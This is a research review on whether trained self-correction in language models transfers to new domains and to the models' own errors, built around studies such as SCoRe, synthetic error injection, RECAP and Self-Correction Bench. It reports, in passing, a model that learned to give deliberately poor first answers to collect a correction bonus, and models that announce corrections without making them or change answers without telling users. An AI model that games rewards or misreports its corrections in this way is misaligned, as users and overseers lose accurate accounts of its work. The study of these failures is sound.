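# Whether trained self-correction transfers to new domains and unfamiliar errors

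## What self-correction is and how its transfer is measured

Self-correction is when a language model finds and fixes an error in its own output without being told the right answer. Developers train models to do this mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer and so tell whether a fix worked. Automatic checkers are rare for much of what people ask of these models, such as answering questions about history or medicine, writing summaries, or reporting what the model did with a user's files. Transfer means that the model also gets better at correcting errors on subjects, or of kinds, that the correction training left out. Transfer is hard to measure because a model can score higher after correction training without correcting anything.

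### The steps of a correction

Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 20 April, and the model answers 47. To correct itself, the model has to start a check, here by counting again, judge the answer wrong, locate the error (it gave March only 30 days), and change the answer to 48. It also has to tell the user that the earlier figure was wrong, because a 48 given without comment is little help to someone who has already copied 47 into a plan.

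Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The model may never recount. It may recount and accept 47, or wrongly identify the number of days in April as the error. It may find the real error but change the answer to 46. Or it may reach 48 in its working and leave 47 in the reply.

Research papers usually cover only the middle of this sequence. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, divides the task into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. This leaves out starting a check, because in most experiments the researcher tells the model to review its answer, so a model can do well without ever checking its work unasked. It also leaves out telling the user, a step that *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes as largely absent from the self-correction literature. That study compares six models' explanations of their own mistakes with their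 accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

### Why researchers turned to training

The easiest way to get a model to correct its answer is to ask it to. Several early papers reported that this worked, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used the same test sets to investigate why. They prompted each model to answer, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

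In some of the earlier successes, the experimenters used the answer key to stop self-correction whenever the model was already right, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%. Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In a constrained writing task, self-correction had looked useful because the second prompt explained the task better than the first. When the first prompt gave a fuller explanation, initial answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Debate between copies of a model also did worse than a majority vote over the same number of independent responses. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and the majority vote reached 88.2%.

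*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the wider literature and reached much the same view. It found no major work in which a model, prompted to criticise itself under fair conditions, improved its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is far easier than producing one, such as writing a sentence that must contain five given words. Models could use reliable feedback when they had it, and the main obstacle was producing it.

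Results from newer models weaken this finding but do not overturn it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to revise their answers to logic puzzles that are hard to solve but trivial to check, and revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. On broader reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the gains were smaller and sometimes negative. On the materials science problems in *MatSciBench* (2025), revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233. The paper's explanation is that checking such a solution takes nearly the same knowledge as producing it.

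If asking a model to correct itself is unreliable, the next option is to train it to do so. In supervised fine-tuning, a model is trained further to imitate example texts, which for self-correction typically contain a wrong attempt followed by a better one. People or another model must supply these examples. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the method works with plentiful data, often more than 100,000 examples, and noted that its use with small datasets was unexplored.

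In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and a scoring rule rewards the good ones, making those behaviours more likely. No one has to write example corrections, but the rule needs a way to score the results, so researchers tend to use mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to both after imitation had brought little improvement.

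A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. It often rechecks its work within that chain, after words such as "Wait" or "However", so it may produce and revise its first answer before the user sees anything. Prompting such a model to correct itself in a separate round tends to help little. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that doing so brought only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, and increased running time. They suggest that the model's built-in checking had already caught the errors that an extra round would catch.

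### Measuring the steps apart

Li ran the most direct test of whether success at one step goes with success at the others. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions and asked it, in separate requests, to say whether each solution was correct, to verify it and fix any errors, and to fix it using a hint about where the error was. The hint came from the model's own attempt to locate the error.

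| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers | Judged wrong | Repaired | Repaired with own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

The weaker GPT-3.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than the stronger DeepSeek. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. Of GPT-3.5's mistakes, 62% were calculation errors, which a model can catch by rechecking its work, while 77% of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek made only 30, so three more repairs would have closed the gap in repair rates. All three models are also old.

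Claude called only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions wrong, yet it repaired 43, so at least 28 of the repairs were to solutions it had judged correct when asked for a verdict. Most likely, the instruction to verify made it solve the problem again, and the second attempt was sometimes better. Those count as repairs in the table, but they are weak evidence that Claude can recognise errors, and there is no reason to expect re-solving to behave like error recognition in a new subject.

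Li also writes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek went from five repairs to eight with them. The hints did hurt the other two models, most likely because they were poor. Two other studies suggest that locating an error helps when the location is right. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), hints from a separate error detector raised GPT-4o-mini's repair rate from 16.9% to 19.9%. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning as distinct steps, name the first faulty one and restart from just before it. Restarts from a point free of errors succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts that left the first mistake in place.

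Li's detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Samanta and colleagues tested right answers as well. Their models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and left 74.9% of right ones unflagged. However, the full procedure corrected only 10.8% of the initially wrong answers, and it made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

### Four kinds of transfer

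The word "transfer" covers several claims, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

Transfer usually means applying self-correction in a new domain. For example, a model learns to correct algebra, and researchers test it on law or chemistry. Papers differ considerably in how far the new domain is from the training domain. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, a training paper from 2026, treats GSM8K and a second mathematics collection as in-domain. Its "out-of-domain" tests are mathematics problems from the Chinese university entrance examination and undergraduate problems in science and engineering. Success on these tests would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether the model can correct a factual error such as a wrong date in a biography.

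A new type of error can appear in a familiar domain. For example, a model trained to correct arithmetic mistakes may misread the question or report the result of a web search it never ran. Recalculating each line catches arithmetic mistakes but not the made-up search result, because no line of the reasoning contains a faulty step.

Another kind of transfer is from supplied errors to the model's own. Researchers often plant a mistake the model didn't make, so that they know exactly what is wrong and where. But skill at fixing planted mistakes may not carry over. Kumar and colleagues found that a model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers while getting worse at correcting its own current mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also reports that models overlook errors in their own turn that they fix in a user's message. Recovery from a planted error doesn't necessarily come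 from correction training, either. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found it in every model tested, including ordinary ones not advertised as trained for it.

The last step is from private reasoning to what the model tells the user. A reasoning model may detect an error in its chain and still present the old answer. It may also change the answer without mentioning that an earlier message was wrong. Improvement at this step would lead to more retractions, in which the model acknowledges that something it stated is wrong. A test that scores only final answers cannot measure these.

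### Repair and harmful revision

Whatever the kind of transfer, measuring it takes two numbers. The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right. The harmful revision rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, set out this division, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works through its consequences. Write *p* for the share of first answers that are right, *r* for the repair rate and *h* for the harmful revision rate. Then

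final accuracy − first accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *h*.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of problems that researchers score before and after revision. Revision raises accuracy only if *r* is larger than *h* × *p* / (1 − *p*). The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. A highly accurate model therefore needs a very low harmful revision rate to avoid losing accuracy, because it has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

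The rate at which a model repairs wrong answers and the rate at which it spoils right ones need to be read together. Yang and colleagues took a small Llama model and changed only the wording of the request to revise. Averaged over three test sets, a neutral request repaired 29.3% of wrong answers and spoiled 9.1% of right ones, while a request that stressed finding faults repaired 48.7% and spoiled 32.2%. The second request just made the model more likely to change its answers, which would look like a large improvement if only repairs were measured. Training can also change one rate with little effect on the other. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), training markedly reduced harmful revisions but barely changed the repair rate.

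The choice of denominator can also mislead. Stav and colleagues, like Kumar and colleagues, report each kind of change as a share of all problems. On one multiple-choice reasoning set, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from wrong to right on 12.75% of problems and from right to wrong on 13.25%. These shares are nearly equal, but only 35% of its first answers were right, so it made about 38% of its right answers wrong and corrected about 20% of its wrong ones.

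A paper that reports only accuracy before and after self-correction doesn't show how often the model fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Reitich shows how large this ambiguity can be with GPT-4's result in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. The model may have spoiled eight right answers and fixed none of its errors, or spoiled seventeen and fixed all nine.

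A hypothetical example shows how this affects claims about transfer. Before correction training, a model answers 500 of 1,000 problems correctly and revises nothing. After training, it gets 700 right at the first attempt, then repairs 40 of its 300 wrong answers and spoils 20 of its 700 right ones, finishing with 720. Of the 220 additional correct answers, 200 came from better first attempts and only a net 20 from correction. The repair rate is 13.3% and the harmful revision rate is 2.9%.

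If the same model corrects 10 wrong answers in a new domain but changes 10 right answers to wrong ones, self-correction adds nothing to its score there, however often it writes "Wait". The score may still have risen because training improved the model's first answers. If the number of correct first answers rose from 400 to 450, a before-and-after comparison would show 50 more problems solved, and a reader could wrongly attribute that gain to self-correction.

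The reverse mistake is also possible, because correction behaviour can transfer in full while its net effect changes sign. Suppose both rates, 13.3% and 2.9%, carry over unchanged to an easier domain where 900 of 1,000 first answers are right. The model repairs about 13 answers and spoils about 26, so it does worse than if it had changed nothing. Tie and colleagues report that on the three hardest tasks in CorrectBench, their collection of reasoning and coding tests, one prompted method let Claude 3.5 Sonnet repair 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoil 7.5% of its right ones. Those rates are good, but by the formula above they would still lower accuracy wherever more than about 84% of first answers were right.

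CorrectBench also contains a real case of the ambiguity. SuperCorrect, a method that fine-tunes a mathematics model for correction, scored 39.3 on a programming test against a baseline of 26.3. Correction may have transferred from mathematics to code, but the difference could as easily come from the underlying model or from better first answers, because CorrectBench compares final scores and uses a shared baseline for fine-tuned systems built on different original models. Another fine-tuned method, DCoT, scored more than 15 points below the baseline on GSM8K.

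### Controls

A higher score in a new domain does not by itself show that correction transferred. A convincing study would need most of the following.

- Scores before and after revision on the same problems, with raw counts, so that readers can work out both rates. For a reasoning model this means extracting the first answer from the chain.
- The untrained model, with the same instruction to revise, on the same new domain. Without it, recovery that was there all along looks like an effect of training.
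- A second model that trained on the same problems with rewards for first answers only. It shows how much of the gain is better solving.
- A fixed set of wrong answers that goes to every model, and a separate test on each model's own errors. Training tends to remove the easy mistakes, and if Li is right about deep errors, a repair rate on what remains can fall even though the model has become better at correcting.
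- An equal budget. Kamoi and colleagues ask for baselines of comparable computational cost, such as a majority vote over independent attempts, along with the best available prompt for the first answer and no access to the answer key.
- Right answers mixed in with the wrong ones whenever the test is of detection.
- For claims about new error types, a list of the types that the training data contained.
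- For claims about honesty towards users, a reading of the reply itself, with a count of how often the model says that its earlier statement was wrong.

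## How correction is trained, and why the source of the training errors matters

Training a model to correct mistakes requires examples of mistakes, which can come from the model itself or from elsewhere. Their source affects how well the training transfers to the model's own errors, even within the same domain.

### Why imitating corrections was not enough

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with supervised fine-tuning and examined how it failed. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. After each answer, right or wrong, they gave the model the same instruction, which said that there might be an error and to correct it "if any". Before any training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

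They then built example corrections from the model's own output in two ways. STaR kept the cases in which the model had gone from a wrong answer to a right one and trained the model to imitate them. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem from a separate attempt. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to keep right answers unchanged. The last two columns give shares of all 500 test problems.

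| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Part of the problem was that the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. This mismatch explains how Pair-SFT could improve correction of a fixed set of wrong answers, even on problems outside the training set, yet make the model worse at correcting its own mistakes.

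The other failure was that the fine-tuned models often repeated the first answer with little or no change. In the last row of the table, revision corrected no wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong.

Reinforcement learning would fix the mismatch by supplying fresh errors, because the model keeps generating new attempts as it changes. But it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same full reward by correcting a poor first answer or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards for single answers also tended to repeat themselves when asked to try again.

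### How SCoRe works

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) so that a model does better by correcting its first answer than by repeating it. The model makes two attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The checker is used only during training.

In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for its second attempt. A penalty grows as its first attempts drift away from those of the original model, so it can't raise its score by improving its first answer and then repeating it. It has to improve the second attempt while the first stays at roughly its old quality.

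In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two scores,

bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where the experiments set α to 10. A second attempt that fixes a wrong answer therefore earns 11, and one that spoils a right answer earns −10. Repeating a right answer earns 1 and repeating a wrong one earns nothing.

Under these rewards, a model would receive 11 in total for getting the first attempt wrong and then fixing it, but only 2 for being right twice. SCoRe keeps the model from learning to fail first by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus never reinforces the first attempt. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write the code behind a chart, reports this failure. Its training optimised both turns together, and with a bonus of only 0.1 the model learned to produce extremely poor first outputs on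 purpose.

Researchers still use the recipe. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) uses it as a baseline for training two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. But it doesn't work everywhere. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), the penalty on first attempts made training collapse and the reward fall to zero, although a model that had first been fine-tuned with supervision stayed stable. S2R, a 2025 method for mathematics, also fine-tunes on examples before reinforcement learning.

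### What SCoRe achieved

On 500 MATH problems, the SCoRe model got 60.0% of first attempts right and 64.4% of second attempts. Revision fixed 29 answers and spoiled 7, whereas the untrained model fixed 23 and spoiled 79. Almost all of the improvement in revision therefore came from leaving right answers alone. The share of wrong first answers that were fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the share of right first answers that were spoiled fell from 30% to about 2%. Pair-SFT fixed 27 answers, two fewer than SCoRe.

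Kumar and colleagues also ran one of the controls needed to support a claim about correction, a model trained with rewards for a single attempt. It got 61.8% of problems right on the first attempt and 59.4% after revision. Someone choosing between the two models would compare this model's 61.8% on one attempt with the correction-trained model's 64.4% on two, a difference of 13 problems. That difference is a better estimate of what correction training added than the 23-point rise in second-attempt accuracy over the untrained model, most of which reflects better first answers and the end of harmful revisions.

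SCoRe's extra attempt uses computation that could instead generate more independent solutions, but revising raised accuracy more. With a total of 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5. The gain from revision depended on both parts of the training method. It fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

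The code experiment gives clearer evidence of correction. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and tested it on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
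| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

First attempts did not improve, so better solving can't account for the higher final score. The model repaired 32% of its wrong answers, up from about 17%. It had learned something about revising that worked on problems from a collection it had not trained on. However, both collections consist of short Python functions to write, scored with tests, and the instruction to revise was the same. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer to unseen problems but little evidence of transfer to unseen domains.

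The same experiment shows that supplied errors can be a misleading test of self-correction. The two methods scored about the same on a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model: Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% and SCoRe 60.6%. But on HumanEval, where each model revised its own programs, Pair-SFT made its programs worse.

### Artificial errors that looked right and did not transfer

If supplied errors are a problem because they differ from the model's own, one remedy is to make them more similar. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this on tasks simple enough to check every step. The idea came from self-driving research, where engineers shift the camera view off centre during training so that the system learns to steer back into its lane.

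Wu and colleagues took correct worked solutions and replaced a step with a wrong version of it, an admission of the mistake, and then the right step. In one multiplication, for example, the altered solution adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum, 96,252. The wrong step stayed in the model's input, but they left it out of the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, so the model learned to notice and correct the mistake but not to produce it. One solution in five contained between one and four such errors.

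Wu and colleagues trained small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They added Sudoku because checking a step of a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, whereas checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only.

Final accuracy hardly moved. On multiplication the gains were below 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma none.

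To see why, they cut solutions off just after the first mistake and had the trained model continue. Some mistakes were artificial, made by the same program as the training errors. Others came from the model's twin, so they were not strictly the model's own. On Sudoku, Qwen detected 94% of the artificial mistakes and 8% of the twin's. On multiplication, Gemma detected 83% and 20%. Qwen did better on multiplication, detecting 100% and 78%, but it corrected 99% of the artificial mistakes and only 40% of the twin's.

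Wu and colleagues tested whether the models missed real errors because the artificial ones were unrealistic. They collected 100 multiplication solutions with real errors and sampled 10,000 artificial errors at the point where each solution went wrong. These samples included the exact wrong line in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. The models had seen about 100,000 wrong steps during training, so they had plenty of practice on the kinds of mistake they later missed.

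The artificial errors differed from real ones in where they occurred. The program inserted them at random, mostly at steps the model would have got right, so the wrong number clashed with the one the model would have calculated. A real error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong. If the model checks that step by calculating again, it is likely to get the same wrong number and miss the error.

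This would also explain the study's oddest finding, that models often wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues say that when a model noticed an error without fixing it, it almost always repeated the error. They also report that Qwen, on multiplication, repeated the original error in 25% of its failures to correct. These statements are hard to reconcile, since Qwen had noticed the error in well over half of those failures, but under either one the models had learned to announce a correction more reliably than to make it.

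*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that wander off topic, admit it and return to the question, again leaving the wandering part out of the loss. The more of these examples the model saw, the more often it tried to correct itself, but its attempts did not become more successful. The researchers kept pushing the model's internal activity off topic throughout the test, which limited how good any second attempt could be.

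Supplied corrections can work when they are introduced earlier in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) added grade-school mathematics with mistakes and immediate corrections to the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language, and accuracy rose. Wu and colleagues gave corrections to small models that had already finished pretraining, so their result may not apply to methods that introduce corrections earlier.

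### Supplied errors that did help

Two studies report success in training a model on errors it had not generated itself. In both, the researchers put the error at the start of the model's reasoning, let the model write the rest, and based the reward on the final result.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote a first step containing either one calculation error or one faulty inference, and Qwen continued from there. Its reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They trained a comparison model in the same way on the same problems, but without the flawed steps.

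| Model | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31% | 20% |
| Trained without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Trained on calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Trained on reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Trained on both | 41% | 24% |

On the ordinary problems, which came from MATH-500, the model trained on both kinds of error did as well as the comparison model. On flawed starts it scored 24%, and the comparison model scored 19%. Each test had only 100 problems, so this is a difference of five answers, and the paper's error bars overlap. The differences between types of error are even smaller.

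A larger test might confirm the gain, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become better at fixing its own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed steps for both training and the test, and the study never measured recovery from errors that Qwen made. The trained model solved the same number of ordinary problems as the comparison model, which hints that it hadn't learned to catch its own mistakes, since that should have helped it solve more.

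The evidence from safety training is much stronger. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method called RECAP to train two reasoning models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests that cautious models tend to refuse, and mathematics. For some of the requests, the model's reasoning began with a passage written by another model, which leaned towards complying if the request was harmful and towards refusing if it was harmless. To earn a high reward, the model had to abandon that direction. Training applied only to the text the model wrote itself.

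Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without the misleading openings. When they planted such openings in the test, the smaller model trained with RECAP gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests, against 79.2% for the comparison model. RECAP also helped when they planted no opening, which matters more for transfer. On prompts that disguise a harmful request, the smaller model's safety score was 88.8% with RECAP and 72.9% without it, and the larger model's was 91.7% with RECAP and 77.6% without it. The smaller model also refused fewer harmless requests. Mathematics scores held steady or rose slightly, although no mathematics problem had a misleading opening.

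Two variations help show where the benefit came from. Training with sound openings instead of misleading ones left the model less safe than training with no openings, presumably because it could earn the reward by following them. Using misleading openings on every harmful request worked less well than using them on half, because the model got no practice at starting its own reasoning.

It is less clear whether RECAP taught the kind of self-correction needed to fix a wrong sum or a wrong date. A safer answer to an ordinary prompt may mean that the model corrected its reasoning partway through, or that it reasoned better from the start. Peng and colleagues report that their models revised their reasoning more often, but they do not separate these two effects, as repair and harmful revision rates would. Checking is also easy in this task, since a model can often recognise a harmful request by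 rereading it.

### Does the model have to practise on its own text?

Kumar and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, conclude that a model must train on its own output. This could mean that the model must make the errors itself or that it must write the corrections itself. The two often occur together, but the evidence for each is different.

RECAP is evidence against the first reading, because another model's errors helped somewhat there. The clearest evidence for the first reading comes from Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They took 2,147 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model almost always solved, found one of its rare failed attempts at each, and cut that attempt off at a point from which the model still recovered about half the time. They then started reinforcement learning from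 these partial attempts.

After the model practised recovery, its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 40.7%. Kim and colleagues also gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions. This lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the model that had practised recovery and by 12.0 for the original. A third model, trained on harder problems and almost as accurate overall, lost 16.9 points, so general skill doesn't explain the better recovery. However, the model that had practised recovery also gained less from a correct start (12.1 points against 20.0), apparently because it had become more likely to abandon its earlier reasoning, right or wrong.

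Collecting new failures from the partly trained model and training it further on them raised average accuracy only from 44.5% to 45.0%. This small gain suggests that the training errors don't have to be the model's latest ones.

Training on a model's own errors does not guarantee success either. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, took wrong attempts by two Qwen3 models and had a copy of each model, given the worked solution, write a correction from the point of error. They kept the corrections that passed a check and trained the models to imitate them. The models became better at predicting such corrections but recovered from errors less often than models trained by the standard method alone. This was a small pilot with 20 to 25 test questions per model, most of which the models could already answer.

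Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, had a small model write its own solutions to problems it often failed, and trained it to match a larger model's predictions for each next word. Accuracy fell in all eight versions they tried, though the main test had only 30 problems and results varied widely between runs. They attribute the drop to the larger model predicting how a solution that had already gone wrong would continue, rather than how to fix it.

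Laid side by side, the studies fit the second reading better.

| Study | Source of the error | Source of the correction | Training | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, SCoRe | The model | The model | Reward | Better on own errors |
| Kim and colleagues | The model, before training | The model | Reward | Better on own errors |
| Peng and colleagues, RECAP | Another model | The model | Reward | Better on supplied errors; safer on ordinary prompts |
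| Amjith and colleagues | Another model | The model | Reward | Perhaps better on supplied errors |
| Kumar and colleagues, STaR | The model, before the latest round | The model, before the latest round | Imitation | Little or none |
| Qiu and Agarwal | The model | A copy that saw the solution | Imitation | None or worse |
| Wu and colleagues | A program | A program | Imitation | Mostly limited to artificial errors |

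Recovery usually improved when the model wrote its own correction and was rewarded for reaching a good answer, regardless of who had made the error. Starting the model from a supplied error seems to do less harm than training it to copy a supplied correction. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) makes a related argument about correct solutions, using the opening of a supplied solution only as a starting point on the grounds that training a model to copy text it would almost never write itself works badly.

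But all the successes in the table used rewards, while all the failures used imitation. These studies can therefore do little to separate the effect of who writes the corrections from the effect of the training method. Rewards also make failed attempts less likely, which imitating successes does not. The closest to a clean comparison is in the SCoRe paper, where Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage, so that the model still learned from its own text but only by copying its successes. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. The model wrote its own training text in both versions, so authorship can't explain the drop. Authorship may explain part of the remaining gain, or the first stage may have produced it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also found reinforcement learning far more effective than fine-tuning on corrections, there for correcting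 false statements, but it too changed the source of the text and the training method together.

The studies also started with different models. Wu and colleagues' small models showed no ability to correct errors before the error training. Kim and colleagues and Peng and colleagues used models descended from DeepSeek-R1, which already go back over their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that appears occasionally, but it can't reward one that never appears. Some of the apparent effect of the training errors may therefore come from what each model could do at the start.

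When training rewards the final answer, it is also unclear which step of correction improved. Qiu and Agarwal gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model half-finished wrong solutions, and it reached a valid solution 63.0% of the time without a worked solution and 88.5% with one. But when they showed models of three sizes the worked solution and asked whether faulty reasoning was correct so far, the models flagged only 13% to 26% of the errors. A model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again without recognizing the error, as with Claude's repairs in Li's experiment. That is enough to earn the reward in mathematics, but it would not help a model tell a user which earlier statement to disregard.

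None of these studies included the experiment needed to separate these explanations. That experiment would start from one model and one set of problems, vary the source of the errors independently of the training method, and test each trained version on its own new mistakes.

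## Why models overlook errors in their own output that they fix in a user's

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognize the error or because it never checked its answer. More knowledge of the subject would fix the first problem, while a habit of checking could in principle transfer to other subjects. Ken Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish these two failures.

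### The same error in two places

Tsui shows a model the same question and wrong answer, identically worded, in two ways. In one version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, it is in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. If the model fixes the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, it evidently had the knowledge to fix it in both.

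The self-correction blind spot is the size of this shortfall:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. One model in the study scored 36.3% when the error was in its own turn and 55.6% when it was in the user's message, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347. The model fixes about 65 errors in its own turn for every 100 it fixes in a user's message.

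The benchmark has three test sets. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers supplied, such as 3 for 1 + 1. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 grade-school math problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into each solution. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder math problems, with mistakes that another language model made without being asked to. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models and compared reasoning models separately. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy and the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error.

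| Test set | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (trivial) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models can leave errors in their own output uncorrected even when they seem to know the right answer. This is clearest on trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. Qwen3-14B surely knows that answer, but with its reasoning mode switched off, it fixed about one of the 286 errors in its own turn.

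The blind spot also appears outside mathematics. Four ordinary models averaged a blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer on 93.1% of the tracking problems when the error was in the user's turn, but on only 12.7% when the error was in its own. Two commercial models had smaller but still large blind spots on the three main sets, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

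The experiment can't show that models are more lenient with their own errors, because the error's position in the conversation changes along with its role label. A user's message calls for a reply, so the model starts a new turn. In the benchmark's published examples, the wrong text in the model's own turn continues to a final answer, where it would be natural to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two factors and therefore limits the claim to "conversational role".

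### Ordinary models do recover from some errors

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* looks like evidence against this, since every model tested sometimes recovered from a mistake in its own turn. The researchers had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used Llama 3.1 405B to alter a detail such as a decimal point or an operator, and then let the original model continue.

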